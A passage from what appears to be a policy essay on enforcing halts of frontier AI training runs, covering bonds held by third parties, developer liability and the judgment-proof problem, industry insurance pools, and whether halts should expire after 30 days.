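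Someone other than the company also has to hold the money. Several large American coal companies guaranteed their own clean-up costs instead of setting funds aside, and then went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A bond made up of an AI company's own shares would fail in the same way, because the shares would collapse just when victims needed the money.

A smaller bond could work for breaches of the halting rule itself. C's developer might forfeit a few billion dollars if it trained past its agreed checkpoint or hid a second run. The developer could afford that sum, and the authority could prove a breach without tracing an attack to C's model.

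### Liability and insurance

Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone, and agrees. The test has a 20% miss rate, so if a pass protected C's developer from lawsuits, the victims would bear all the losses from a miss.

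Liability fails when the harm is greater than the company can pay, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. In the earlier example, one dangerous run in a hundred leads to a disaster 5,000 times as bad as a wrongful halt. Suppose B's developer has assets worth 200 times H. If it continues, its expected liability is

0.3 × 0.01 × 200 = 0.6

The expected harm to everyone is 15, so the developer bears only 4% of it, or about 0.60. If the developer also bore the whole cost of a wrongful halt, stopping B would cost it at least 0.70. A developer that cared only about money would therefore keep training, even if courts always found the culprit and awarded everything the culprit owned.

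Insurance could help by adding an insurer's money and by charging careless companies more, but it cannot cover the largest losses. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. AI companies could share the risk, as American nuclear operators do. Each operator buys private insurance, and all of them must contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. A similar pool would give each AI developer a financial interest in the others' safety, but the nuclear pool holds only about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide who pays for damage beyond that.

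Liability also works slowly, since courts act only after someone has suffered harm. It is more useful for harms like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim can identify the company and the company can afford to pay, than for the rare disasters that account for nearly all of M in the example.

### Halts that expire

An expiry date, such as the 30-day limit suggested earlier, protects the developer when officials are slow. If B then resumes without a test, the public bears the burden of that slowness instead.

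Deadlines can also lead to worse decisions. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems afterward than drugs it approved at other times. An AI authority might similarly release B on the thirtieth day because its officials had run out of time. It could also make the opposite mistake and renew the halt routinely. Around Lake Tahoe, the planning agency missed its original deadline and extended the ban. After the plan arrived, a lawsuit kept much of the land closed for about three more years.

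A rule that changed who pays after 30 days, instead of releasing the run, would avoid some of these problems. B's developer would bear its own losses for the first 30 days. If the authority then wanted more time, it would have to publish its reasons and pay for any chips the developer could not use elsewhere. Payments would stop if the developer caused the delay, for instance by withholding a checkpoint. The authority would have a reason to hurry, and B would stay halted until someone had tested it.
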